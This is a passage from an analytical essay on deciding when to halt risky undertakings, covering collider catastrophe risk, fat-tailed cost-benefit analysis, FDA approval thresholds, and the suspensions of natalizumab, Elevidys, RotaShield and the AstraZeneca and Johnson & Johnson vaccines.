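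Kent proposed using the standards that governments already apply to radiation. He argued that to be consistent with them, the risk of extinction would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even on very risk-tolerant assumptions and with no weight on future generations. That is two million times stricter than the bound from Dar and colleagues. Counting future lives would make the limit stricter still.

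This is a good argument against treating the supernova bound as enough, but it is less persuasive as a general rule. Because it takes the limit from radiation policy and not from anything about the collider, a machine that might cure cancer would face the same limit as one that might find a new particle. Kent's procedural advice seems easier to accept. He wanted institutions to agree on limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and to consult experts with no stake in the result. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) illustrates the need for such experts when it notes that a delay at Brookhaven could well have benefited its rival, CERN.

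### Putting a price on the physics

Neither the Brookhaven review nor Dar and colleagues put a value on what RHIC might discover. Richard Posner, an American federal judge, tried to do so in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He guessed that the research was worth $250 million a year. The collider had cost $600 million to build and cost $130 million a year to run. Over ten years, with a discount rate of 3 percent, its benefits would exceed its costs by about $400 million if it were perfectly safe. He then valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion and assumed that the chance of disaster was 1 in 10 million a year. This adds an expected loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the ten years after discounting, so RHIC's expected costs exceed its benefits by about $100 million.

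On Posner's other figures, the stopping threshold is about 1 in 12 million a year. Doubling the guessed benefit raises it to 1 in 2 million, because most of the first $250 million covers the collider's costs. The threshold therefore depends a good deal on the value of the science, which nobody knew.

The other inputs are no more certain. With the supernova bound of 1 in 500 million a year, the expected loss falls to at most $1.2 million a year, and the collider passes easily. But $600 trillion for extinction is only $100,000 for each person alive at the time. At the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation now uses to value preventing one death, extinction would cost about $85 quadrillion. The expected loss under the supernova bound could then be as high as $170 million a year, and the collider would fail again.

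Physicists mainly disputed the probability. Jaffe and colleagues had declined to do a risk analysis, saying that compelling arguments excluded a disaster beyond any reasonable level of concern. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, by the physicist Joseph Kapusta (2008), discusses Posner's proposals and concludes that scientists need to communicate better with the public, so that people worry less about unreasonable fears and more about serious threats. On this view, we learn nothing about colliders by multiplying an invented probability by an enormous loss.

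Posner's figure of 1 in 10 million did not come from physics. But anyone who decides to switch on the collider is treating the risk as below some threshold, even if they never state one. A physicist who says a disaster is impossible must also believe its probability is below 1 in 12 million, and it is reasonable to ask how often experts are wrong when they are that sure.

As at Hells Canyon, waiting was also an option, since the same experiments could have been run a year later. Once the collider existed, a year's delay would have cost about $30 million on Posner's figures, plus whatever the laboratory spent on the idle machine. If extinction is valued at $600 trillion, a 1-in-20-million chance that another year of study would reveal a real danger in time to stop would have justified spending the $30 million. Delaying the Manhattan Project would have been harder to justify because the country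 was at war.

### When the calculation is the main risk

Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), although physicists had published no such figure. A number that small describes the risk only if the argument behind it is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this point formally. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

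P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

An expert's calculation gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument holds. The argument may fail because the theory is wrong, the model leaves something out, or someone made an arithmetic mistake.

Suppose the calculated risk is 10⁻⁴⁰, the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is 1 in 10,000. The first term is then about 10⁻⁴⁰ and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. The second term makes up almost all of the risk, so refining the calculation until it gives 10⁻⁸⁰ would make almost no difference.

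A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. The Castle Bravo calculation was wrong, and later work in string theory undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's argument that colliders of the time could not make black holes. No global catastrophe followed in either case, and P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, can also be very small. When a safety argument fails, we are left with whatever risk we would have estimated without it, which can be low because most experiments do not destroy the world.

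The best remedy is a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses. If it too has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the total in the example falls to 1 in 10 billion. It therefore helped that physicists could cite both theory and old stars as evidence that the LHC was safe. Real arguments are rarely fully independent, because the same people tend to check them with the same textbooks. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent recommends having one team make the case for safety and another attack it. Ord makes a similar suggestion about the Manhattan Project.

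None of this gives a value for P(X | not A). For a danger outside known physics, the value is a matter of judgment, and someone who dislikes a project can always choose one high enough to condemn it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the resulting objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities count, a large enough imagined catastrophe could rule out almost anything. It replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI, where the probabilities that people claim are far from tiny. That may be right, but it doesn't answer the objection for colliders, where the probabilities are tiny.

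### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Economists ran into the same problem with climate change. Most forecasts of warming cluster around a moderate figure, but a few allow for something far worse. An analyst can ignore the extreme outcomes if their probability falls fast enough as they get worse, but not if it falls too slowly, in which case the distribution has a fat tail. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails could overwhelm ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a result he called the *dismal theorem*.

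1. People value extra consumption more when they are poorer. With a risk aversion coefficient of gamma, cutting consumption to a tenth multiplies the value of an extra dollar by 10 to the power of gamma. There is no limit to this as consumption approaches zero.
2. Future consumption is uncertain, and nobody knows exactly how uncertain. Analysts have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data.
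3. If they knew the spread, they could use a bell curve, whose tail thins out very fast. Allowing for the chance that the true spread is wider than it looks gives a curve with a fat tail.
4. To decide how much to give up now for an extra dollar in the future, they multiply the value of that dollar in each outcome by the outcome's probability and add up the results.
5. In a fat enough tail, the value of the dollar rises faster than the probability falls. The sum is infinite, and society should apparently give up almost everything today to have a little more in the worst futures.

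A simplified example with a gamma of 2 shows how this happens. The contribution in each case is the probability multiplied by the value of an extra dollar:

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Thin-tailed probability | Contribution | Fat-tailed probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 10⁻² | 1 | 10⁻² | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁴ | 100 |
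| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.000000001 | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 |

The contributions soon become negligible with the thin tail, but with the fat tail each worse outcome matters ten times as much as the last, although it is ten times less likely. The tail in Weitzman's theorem is even fatter.

Weitzman did not think society should spend everything on the climate, so he made the answer finite by setting a limit on how bad the loss could be. He compared this limit to the value of a statistical life for civilization as a whole. But economists know very little about the limit, and the answer then depends mainly on it and much less on the things they usually study.

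William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of the climate, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption nears zero. A society with such preferences would pay almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of zero consumption, and real societies don't behave like that. He also pointed out that people can learn and change course. When he put extreme values into his model, it produced a catastrophe only if the climate was very sensitive, the damage was very severe and governments failed to respond.

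The first of these objections looks right. In Jones's version with a gamma of 2, where today's US consumption has a utility of 6 and death has a utility of 0, someone living on a thousandth of today's consumption has a utility of −993. The formula thus treats extreme poverty as more than a hundred times as bad as losing a good life, but economists did not fit it to anything like such poverty. If no outcome can be worse than extinction, and extinction is a finite loss, the infinity disappears. This still leaves Weitzman's more modest point that the size of the worst loss, and how slowly its probability falls, can matter more than everything in the middle of the distribution.

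Expected benefits can also be infinite. With a gamma of 0.5, utility grows with the square root of consumption, without limit. Suppose that a technology has a 1-in-10 chance of multiplying consumption by 100, a 1-in-100 chance of multiplying it by 10,000, and so on indefinitely. Each possibility adds the same amount to expected utility, so the total is infinite. In the one-off rule, U1 is then infinite and the stopping threshold reaches 100 percent, which would justify any risk short of certain destruction. If both tails are fat and utility is unbounded in both directions, expected utility becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Bounding utility removes both problems but requires choosing the bounds.

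A regulator who acts on a remote chance of disaster but ignores an equally remote chance of an enormous benefit therefore needs a reason for treating them differently. One possible reason is that the disaster would be irreversible. If physicists missed a great discovery at RHIC this year, they might still make it later, but nobody could undo the destruction of the Earth.

### More than one catastrophe

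Each of these calculations covers a single danger. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show that assessing dangers separately can lead to the wrong decision even when each calculation is correct. Removing a major threat costs enough to make society noticeably poorer, which changes whether it should pay to remove the next one.

Suppose that society faces five similar threats. Removing any one of them would be worth giving up 20 percent of consumption permanently, and would cost 15 percent. Each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself. With a gamma of 2, Martin and Pindyck's formula gives these results for removing several:

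| Threats removed | Worth, as a share of consumption | Cost, as a share of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 42.9% | 38.6% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 55.6% | 55.6% |

The best plan is to remove two threats and accept the other three. Removing all five is very slightly worse than removing none, because five successive cuts of 15 percent leave people with only 44 percent of their consumption, and at that level each further cut hurts much more.

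Halting a risky technology can be one of these projects, in which society gives up the benefits the technology would have brought. If losing the extra consumption is equivalent to a 15 percent cut, halting the technology makes sense as a first project whenever removing the danger is worth more than 15 percent of consumption. If society has already paid to remove one other threat, removing the danger has to be worth about 18 percent, and after two, about 21 percent.

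## Natalizumab and Elevidys: halting treatments for severe disease

Unlike physicists, who had no collider disasters to count, drug regulators can count at least some of the patients a treatment harms, and clinical trials show roughly how many it helps. These data help regulators decide when to halt a treatment, but the decision is still hard when the disease is severe, because patients can die from going without the drug as well as from taking it.

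### The regulator's two errors

A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug that does no good and has harmful side effects (a Type I error, or false positive). It can also refuse a drug that works (a Type II error, or false negative).

Refusing a good drug attracts less attention than approving a bad one. When a bad drug kills people, their families can complain to the regulator, the newspapers or a court, but people who die because a regulator turned down a good drug usually don't know it would have saved them. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to worry more about bad approvals, even when refusals do more harm.

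To limit bad approvals, regulators normally ask for a trial result that a useless drug would achieve by luck at most 2.5 percent of the time. The FDA has traditionally wanted two such trials, which cuts the chance to about 1 in 1,600. The 2.5 percent standard is the same for a fatal cancer as for a mild complaint. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked what the rate would be if regulators minimized the total harm from approving bad drugs and rejecting good ones. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) had set out the method in an earlier paper with the same title. They note that the usual standards came to medicine from other industries, mainly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does far less damage than denying dying patients a good drug.

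### Calculating the best false-positive rate

The method, Bayesian decision analysis, assigns each outcome a probability and a score for harm to health, from 0 for no harm to 1 for death. It then selects the rule with the lowest expected harm.

They start by assuming that a new drug has a 50 percent chance of working. Approving a useless drug is assigned a harm of 0.07 per patient, derived from US data on the harm done by medical treatment in general. For refusing a working drug, the harm per patient is the average severity of the disease under existing treatments. To measure severity, they add the year's deaths to the years that patients lived with disability, weighted by how bad the disability was, and divide by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Severity comes to 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

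Let c1 be the cost of approving a useless drug, c2 the cost of refusing a working one, and P the probability, after the trial, that the drug is useless. Approval is the better choice when

P × c1 < (1 − P) × c2, or equivalently P < c2/(c1 + c2).

This is a stopping threshold, although the harm is much smaller than a catastrophe. The threshold is 91 percent (0.71/0.78) for pancreatic cancer and 42 percent (0.05/0.12) for prostate cancer. A regulator following this rule would approve a pancreatic cancer drug with only a one-in-ten chance of working.

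The next step is to turn the threshold into a passing score for the trial. The score, Z, measures how much better the treated patients did than the control group, in units of the variation that chance alone would produce. A useless drug scores 0 on average and a working drug scores D, which grows with the size of the trial. The best passing score is

Z* = D/2 − ln(c2/c1)/D.

If both errors were equally harmful, the passing score would be halfway between 0 and D. The score is lower for a worse disease. The trial's size also matters, because a larger trial exposes more people to a drug that may be useless and keeps a good drug off the market for longer. For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes D about 2.8 and the passing score about 0.6, compared with the usual 1.96. A useless drug would pass 27.9 percent of the time. For prostate cancer, the best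 trial has 2,414 patients in each group, and a useless drug would pass 1.2 percent of the time. In their later version, Isakov and colleagues give ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

Applying both rules to 100 useless and 100 working drugs, in trials of these sizes, gives the following results:

| | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs refused |
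|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer, usual rule | 2.5 | 19 |
| Pancreatic cancer, best rule | 28 | 1 |
| Prostate cancer, usual rule | 2.5 | 1 |
| Prostate cancer, best rule | 1 | 2 |

The pancreatic figure relies on generous assumptions. One is that a working drug removes the whole burden of the disease, which few cancer drugs do. If a working drug removed only a tenth of the burden, the best false-positive rate in a trial of the same size would be about 8 percent. If instead only one candidate drug in five worked, the best rate would be about 14 percent. With both changes, it would fall to about 3 percent, close to the usual standard. Montazerhodjat and Lo also show that assuming a 60 percent chance that the drug works would raise the best rate to 51.2 percent. Their argument that the standard should depend on the disease is much stronger than any of the particular numbers.

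The FDA has begun to allow some flexibility. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the FDA's 2026 draft guidance permits certain trials that do not follow the usual false-positive rate if the company and the agency agree and the company justifies the design in other ways.

### Natalizumab's suspension and return

In the model, the regulator decides once, but a real regulator can also change its mind after approving a drug. The FDA approved natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, in November 2004 for relapsing multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. The drug keeps immune cells out of the brain. The FDA based its approval on first-year results from trials planned to last two years.

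In February 2005 the makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, withdrew natalizumab because three patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection. Two of them died. The virus that causes PML is common and usually harmless, but it can attack the brain when the immune system doesn't control it.

There was strong evidence that natalizumab worked. In AFFIRM, the main two-year trial, patients on the drug had an average of 0.23 relapses a year, compared with 0.73 for patients on a placebo. A lasting increase in disability occurred in 17 percent of patients on natalizumab and 29 percent of those on the placebo. California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri* describes the drug as about twice as effective as its rivals at preventing relapses.

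Nobody knew how many other patients had the infection. During the suspension, researchers checked for it by scanning the brains of people who had taken natalizumab in trials and testing the spinal fluid of 396 of them. They found no cases beyond the three already known, which put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 17.9 months of treatment, according to Relias Media's *Natalizumab in Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis*. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000.

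In March 2006 an FDA advisory panel held a two-day hearing on natalizumab. According to Wray, in *PR View*, more than 40 patients came, mostly to argue for the drug's return, while the family of Anita Smith, who had died of the infection, argued against it. Many of the patients knew from experience what they were losing, which made the harm of withholding a good drug visible. Such a group is unusual, because a delay before a drug's first approval doesn't create one.

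FDAnews' *Panel Recommends Returning Tysabri to Market* reports that the panel voted unanimously to bring natalizumab back, and 7 to 5 to let patients take it as their first treatment. The FDA was stricter when it allowed sales again in June. Its *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* explains that the drug was for patients whom other treatments had not helped or who could not tolerate them, and that patients should not take it with other drugs that affect the immune system. Everyone had to join the TOUCH distribution program, which also collected data on the infection. FDAnews (2006) reported that the agency acknowledged more patients would die.

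### What the suspension achieved

The suspension lasted about 15 months. If patients spent that time on older drugs that prevented half as many relapses, every 1,000 of them had roughly 300 extra relapses and avoided slightly less than one infection. Most relapses fade, although some leave permanent damage. The infection is much worse, killing about 20 percent of those who get it and seriously disabling 40 percent of the survivors, according to *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment*. Even so, 300 relapses is a lot of harm to accept in order to avoid one infection.

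That is clear only in hindsight, however. If the scans had revealed 30 more infections, the risk would have been about 1 in 100, and far fewer patients should have gone back on the drug. As with the Hells Canyon dams, waiting was valuable because the results could have changed the decision. The case for a long suspension is weaker, because the companies were examining people who had already taken the drug and could have done so with it still on the market, although the halt did protect other patients in the meantime.

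Three cases were too few to show who was most at risk, and hardly anyone had taken the drug long enough to show what happened after several years of treatment. Doctors learned both only after sales resumed. In *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, Gary Bloomgren and colleagues (2012) counted 212 infections among nearly 100,000 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000, about twice the earlier estimate. A blood test for antibodies to the virus separated patients with very different risks. Those without antibodies had a risk of at most about 0.09 per 1,000. The risk was about 11 per 1,000 among patients who had antibodies, had previously taken immune-suppressing drugs and had been on natalizumab for two to four years.

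The antibody test removed most of the reason for suspending treatment in patients without antibodies, but the first risk estimate had been far too low for patients at highest risk. Even if regulators had known the average risk accurately, a single decision for all patients would have been wrong for one of these groups.

### How much risk patients accept

The hearing showed that some patients wanted the drug despite the danger, but people who travel to a hearing may not be typical. In *Multiple Sclerosis Patients' Benefit-Risk Preferences*, Johnson and colleagues (2009) tried to measure the trade-off with a stated-preference survey, in which patients with MS repeatedly chose between two hypothetical treatments. The treatments differed in the number of relapses, the time until disability worsened, and the risk of dying from PML, liver failure or leukemia.

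A statistical model turns such choices into a score for each feature of a treatment. The highest acceptable risk is the one that cancels the benefit. Suppose that a two-year delay in worsening disability adds 0.6 to a treatment's score, and each extra death per 1,000 patients subtracts 0.3. Patients would then accept up to 2 extra deaths per 1,000 for the two-year delay. If a four-year delay added 1.2, they would accept up to 4, so a larger benefit raises the threshold.

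In the survey, patients cared most about delaying disability. They would accept more than 1 death per 1,000 patients a year in exchange for fewer relapses and slower progression. In 2006, natalizumab's risk looked lower than that. The infection rate then estimated from scans implies about 0.45 deaths per 1,000 patients a year, even if two-thirds of infections were fatal. For the highest-risk group, identified later, the figure is about 1.1 if 20 percent of infections were fatal. That is close to the limit, even without counting survivors disabled by the infection.

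Hypothetical choices are weaker evidence than real ones, and patients may misjudge the real risk. *A systematic review to explore patients’ MS knowledge and MS risk knowledge* describes a study in which 51.5 percent of patients underestimated the risk of infection after two years on natalizumab. A survey with clearly stated risks can show what patients would accept if they understood them, which is more useful to a regulator than patients' guesses about a particular drug's risk.

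Regulators have good reason to consider these preferences, because a patient who takes natalizumab is risking mainly their own life. Two patients with the same prognosis can make different choices. Any risk from the Brookhaven collider, by contrast, was shared by everyone on Earth, so people could not choose individually whether to accept it.

### Elevidys and the 2025 deaths

The FDA had solid evidence of natalizumab's benefit before it learned of the danger. It had much less evidence of benefit for Elevidys, Sarepta Therapeutics' gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this inherited disease lack working dystrophin, a protein that keeps muscle cells intact. They gradually lose the ability to walk, and most die young. A single infusion of Elevidys uses a virus to deliver a gene for a shortened version of dystrophin.

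The FDA first approved Elevidys in June 2023 through its accelerated pathway, which lets a company sell a drug based on early evidence that it will probably help, while further trials check whether it does. For Elevidys, the evidence was that patients' muscles made the shortened protein. The main trial, EMBARK, randomly assigned 125 boys to the therapy or a placebo. After a year, treated boys had gained about 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and the placebo group about 1.9, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Treated boys did somewhat better on other measures, such as how quickly they got up from the floor. In June 2024, Peter Marks, who ran the FDA center responsible, overruled its reviewers and granted full approval for patients who could walk. At the same time, the agency gave accelerated approval for those who could not, as NeurologyLive (2026) recounts.

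By June 2025, two boys who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys, and Sarepta had stopped shipping it for such patients. A 51-year-old in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy that used the same virus also died of liver failure. On July 18 the FDA halted Sarepta's trials of the related therapies and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, which WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025) called highly unusual. The company said it had no new safety information about patients who could walk and wanted families and doctors to make their own choice, according to Muscular Dystrophy News' *Sarepta voluntarily halts Elevidys shipments in US after FDA request*.

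Sarepta gave in three days later, citing the need for a good working relationship with the regulator. The FDA was also investigating the death of an 8-year-old boy in Brazil. On July 28 it concluded that Elevidys had not caused his death and recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* described the reversal as scientifically puzzling because the announcement did not address the three earlier deaths. But those deaths were all among people who could not walk, so Sarepta had a reasonable case for treating the two groups differently, even though it also had a commercial interest in doing so.

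In November 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Elevidys for patients who cannot walk and added its strongest warning to the label. It advised weekly liver tests for at least three months after treatment and ordered a study of about 200 patients to measure the risk of serious liver injury.

For boys who could still walk, the full halt lasted about a week. Because Duchenne progresses over years, they missed little treatment. The halt also produced little information beyond the finding about the boy in Brazil. The halt for patients who cannot walk has lasted much longer. Sarepta is testing whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, can protect the liver in about 25 of these patients (Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, 2026). The company expects to finish enrolling them by the end of 2026 and to have 12-week results in early 2027 (Sarepta Therapeutics, 2026).

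That trial may show whether sirolimus reduces liver injury, but it is too small to show that deaths have become rare. If none of 25 patients dies, the true death rate could still be as high as about 11 percent, compared with 1.5 percent if none of 200 patients dies.

### Whether an unproven benefit should count

The benefit of Elevidys is still in dispute. In January 2026 Sarepta announced that the therapy had slowed boys' decline by at least 70 percent over three years. The time treated boys took to get up from the floor had increased by 0.65 seconds, compared with 2.71 seconds in a comparison group, according to Institut de Myologie's *Increasing efficacy of Elevidys in DMD*. Those would be large benefits for a disease that otherwise keeps getting worse. But the comparison group came from outside the trial, because the boys on placebo had received Elevidys after the first year. Researchers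 chose and weighted the outside patients to resemble the treated boys, though the groups may still have differed in unmeasured ways.

The one-off rule suggests counting an unconfirmed benefit in proportion to the chance that it is real. Ignoring the benefit until a trial confirms it would deny patients a treatment that will probably help them, and for someone losing muscle every month, the harm from delay is irreversible. Accepting the company's figure at face value is no better.

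A larger claimed benefit should raise the threshold for halting a treatment only if the evidence supports the claim. Suppose that a boy can expect the equivalent of 20 more good years without treatment, and that a therapy adds 5 if it works. If it is certain to work, U1 is 25 and the highest acceptable risk of death is 1 − 20/25, or 20 percent. If it has a one-in-five chance of working, the expected gain is 1 year and the limit falls to 1 − 20/21, or just under 5 percent. If the company claims a gain of 10 years, but the evidence suggests that gain is only half as likely, or one in ten, the expected gain is still 1 year and the limit stays the same.

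Patients also lose less by waiting for evidence when the benefit is in doubt. In the same example, a patient who misses the treatment loses 1 year on average instead of 5, and a good trial could spare later patients a dangerous infusion that does nothing. Waiting is particularly useful for Elevidys because an infusion can't be reversed, whereas a patient can stop taking natalizumab and its effects wear off over time. A boy who waits can have the infusion later, unless he loses the ability to walk in the meantime and no longer qualifies.

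Accelerated approval is a compromise that lets a company sell a therapy based on a probable benefit but requires a trial to confirm it. Once the therapy is on sale, though, families have less reason to accept a chance of getting a placebo, and companies have less to gain from a trial that might fail. Since 2022, the FDA has been able to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

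## Vaccine pauses: the same side effect against different benefits

A vaccine does more good where the disease is more common and deadlier. The same side effect can therefore justify stopping a vaccine in a country where the disease kills few people, but not in one where it kills many.

### RotaShield in the United States

Rotavirus infects nearly every child in the world and can cause severe diarrhea. The first vaccine against it, RotaShield, went on sale in the United States in 1998. In earlier trials of rotavirus vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants given a placebo developed intussusception, in which the bowel folds in on itself and becomes blocked. The difference could easily have been due to chance.

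By July 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had received 15 reports of the condition in vaccinated infants, and it asked doctors to postpone further doses. Its investigators concluded that RotaShield caused one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. In October the manufacturer, Wyeth, took the vaccine off the market and the CDC's advisory committee stopped recommending it. About 600,000 children had received it by then (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021, *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story*).

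Each year, rotavirus killed 20 to 40 American children and put more than 50,000 in the hospital. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, the medical bodies behind the decision thought fluids given by mouth could prevent most of the severe complications. In terms of the one-off rule, they thought children would keep most of the benefit without the vaccine.

The 20 to 40 deaths happened even though doctors could already give fluids, which weakens that reasoning. About 4 million babies were born in the United States each year, so vaccinating all of them would have caused 400 to 800 bowel obstructions. Fewer than 1 percent of such cases are fatal in rich countries, so at most 8 babies would have died. If the vaccine had prevented 80 percent of rotavirus deaths, it would have saved 16 to 32 children. Even in the United States, then, a simple count of deaths favors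 the vaccine. The committee could prefer stopping only if it gave extra weight to harm that a vaccine does to a healthy infant, or expected doctors to get better at treating the diarrhea.

### RotaShield in poorer countries

The benefit was far larger in poorer countries. *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* (Patel, Clark and colleagues, 2012) reports that rotavirus killed about 453,000 children in 2008, almost all of them in low- and middle-income countries. The American committee recognized this difference, and CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* says the decision might not apply in places with much more of the disease. But RotaShield's withdrawal in the United States also ended plans to use it in those places.

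The ethicist Charles Weijer argued at the time that researchers should test the vaccine in poorer countries, a view that *Human-animal chimeras for vaccine development* endorses. One objection was that officials there would be giving children a vaccine that Americans considered too dangerous for their own. There were also medical objections, because intussusception kills more often where families live far from a surgeon, and oral vaccines tend to work less well in poor countries.

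Published figures allow a rough estimate of what the world lost. Patel and colleagues modeled rotavirus vaccination in 158 low- and middle-income countries, where 123.6 million children are born each year. They assumed that the vaccine would reach infants who already got other routine vaccines on time, and that it would work as well as later rotavirus vaccines had in trials. It would then prevent about 155,800 deaths a year. For RotaShield's harm, suppose that every infant received it, that it caused 2 obstructions per 10,000, and that a quarter of them were fatal, the highest rate that Patel and colleagues used for any region:

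123,600,000 × 2/10,000 × 0.25 ≈ 6,200 deaths a year.

Even on these harsh assumptions, the vaccine would have prevented 25 deaths for each one it caused.

The first replacements reached the market in 2006, after trials that each enrolled more than 60,000 infants to look for the same side effect. The World Health Organization (WHO) waited for further trials in Africa and Asia and recommended rotavirus vaccines for all countries in 2009. If RotaShield had gone through the same steps starting in 1999, poorer countries might have started vaccinating seven years sooner. Seven years of the full program would have saved a net total of about 1 million lives.

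That figure is optimistic, because nobody had shown that RotaShield worked well in the poorest countries, and donors might not have paid for it. If it had been half as effective and reached half as many infants, it would have saved about 250,000 lives. Bhan and Green (2011) write in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* that the failure to test and use RotaShield may have led to millions of deaths. This looks too high, since even immediate use in all 158 countries from 1999 to 2009 would have saved about 1.5 million lives. Any of these losses would be far larger than the harm that Americans avoided.

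The same figures give a stopping threshold for each setting. Counting only deaths, the highest acceptable rate of obstruction is the number of rotavirus deaths prevented, divided by the share of obstructions that are fatal:

| | United States | 158 poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths prevented per 10,000 births | 0.04 to 0.08 | 12.6 |
| Share of obstructions that are fatal | 1% | 25% |
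| Highest acceptable rate of obstruction per 10,000 | 4 to 8 | 50 |
| RotaShield's rate per 10,000 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |

The threshold is at least six times higher in the poorer countries, even though an obstruction is 25 times as likely to be fatal there. The American committee set a stricter limit than this count would justify, and in practice that limit applied worldwide.

The replacement vaccines cause about 1 to 6 extra obstructions per 100,000 infants, according to *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines*, and health authorities kept recommending them. But in 2009 the WHO made a milder version of the same mistake by advising against starting the vaccine after 15 weeks of age, because obstructions are more common in older infants. In many poor countries, families often bring their babies in late for vaccination. Patel and colleagues estimated that dropping the limit would prevent another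 47,200 deaths a year and cause another 294. The WHO relaxed its advice in 2013.

### The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson pauses

In early March 2021, European doctors reported blood clots in people who had recently received the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. By March 10, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, knew of 30 cases among about 5 million recipients, according to *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022). That was no higher than the normal rate. But a few patients had a rare and dangerous combination of clots and low platelets, the blood cells that help clots form.

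Nineteen of the 28 countries that Jain and Lorgelly studied paused the vaccine. The EMA announced on March 18 that the benefits outweighed the risks, and these countries resumed after pausing for about a week. Denmark and Norway, which the study left out, never resumed. A week was long enough to check that clots in general had not become more common, but not to determine whether the vaccine caused the rare combination. On April 7, when most countries had already resumed, the EMA concluded that the vaccine might cause it.

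A week later, on April 13, US agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six cases of the same condition among about 6.8 million recipients (Advisory Board, 2021). They lifted the pause ten days later, by which time reviewers had found 15 cases, all in women and most in women under 50. The agencies had warned doctors not to treat the condition with heparin, a standard drug for clots, because heparin could make it worse. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* describes how, before recommending that vaccination resume, the CDC's advisers compared the hospitalizations and deaths that the vaccine would prevent over six months with the clotting cases it would cause.

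The pause itself prevented very few cases. Americans had received 6.8 million doses in about six weeks, so ten more days at that pace would have added roughly 1.6 million doses and one to three cases. The advice about heparin probably mattered more, and the agencies could have issued it without a pause, although fewer doctors might have noticed it.

Meanwhile, people who missed a dose remained unprotected. *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19* (2021) modeled the pauses in France and Italy and found that the interruption would cause far more deaths than clots would, even on the worst assumptions about the vaccine. The comparison is only an order-of-magnitude one, but the difference was large.

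### Benefit and harm by age

The risk of clots and the danger from COVID-19 both varied from person to person. In April 2021 the Winton Centre at the University of Cambridge compared the two for different ages and levels of infection in *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021). It weighed the clots against the intensive care admissions that the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks, treating a clot and an admission as similarly serious.

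If 2 people in 10,000 caught the virus each day, as in the UK that March, about 2,200 of every 100,000 people in their twenties would become infected over 16 weeks. The centre's figures imply that about one of them would need intensive care. The vaccine was assumed to prevent 80 percent of such admissions, or 0.8 in this group, but it would also cause 1.1 serious clots.

The Winton Centre repeated this for older people and for higher levels of infection. All the figures are per 100,000 people:

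| Age | Serious clots caused | Admissions prevented, 2 infections per 10,000 a day | 6 per 10,000 | 20 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
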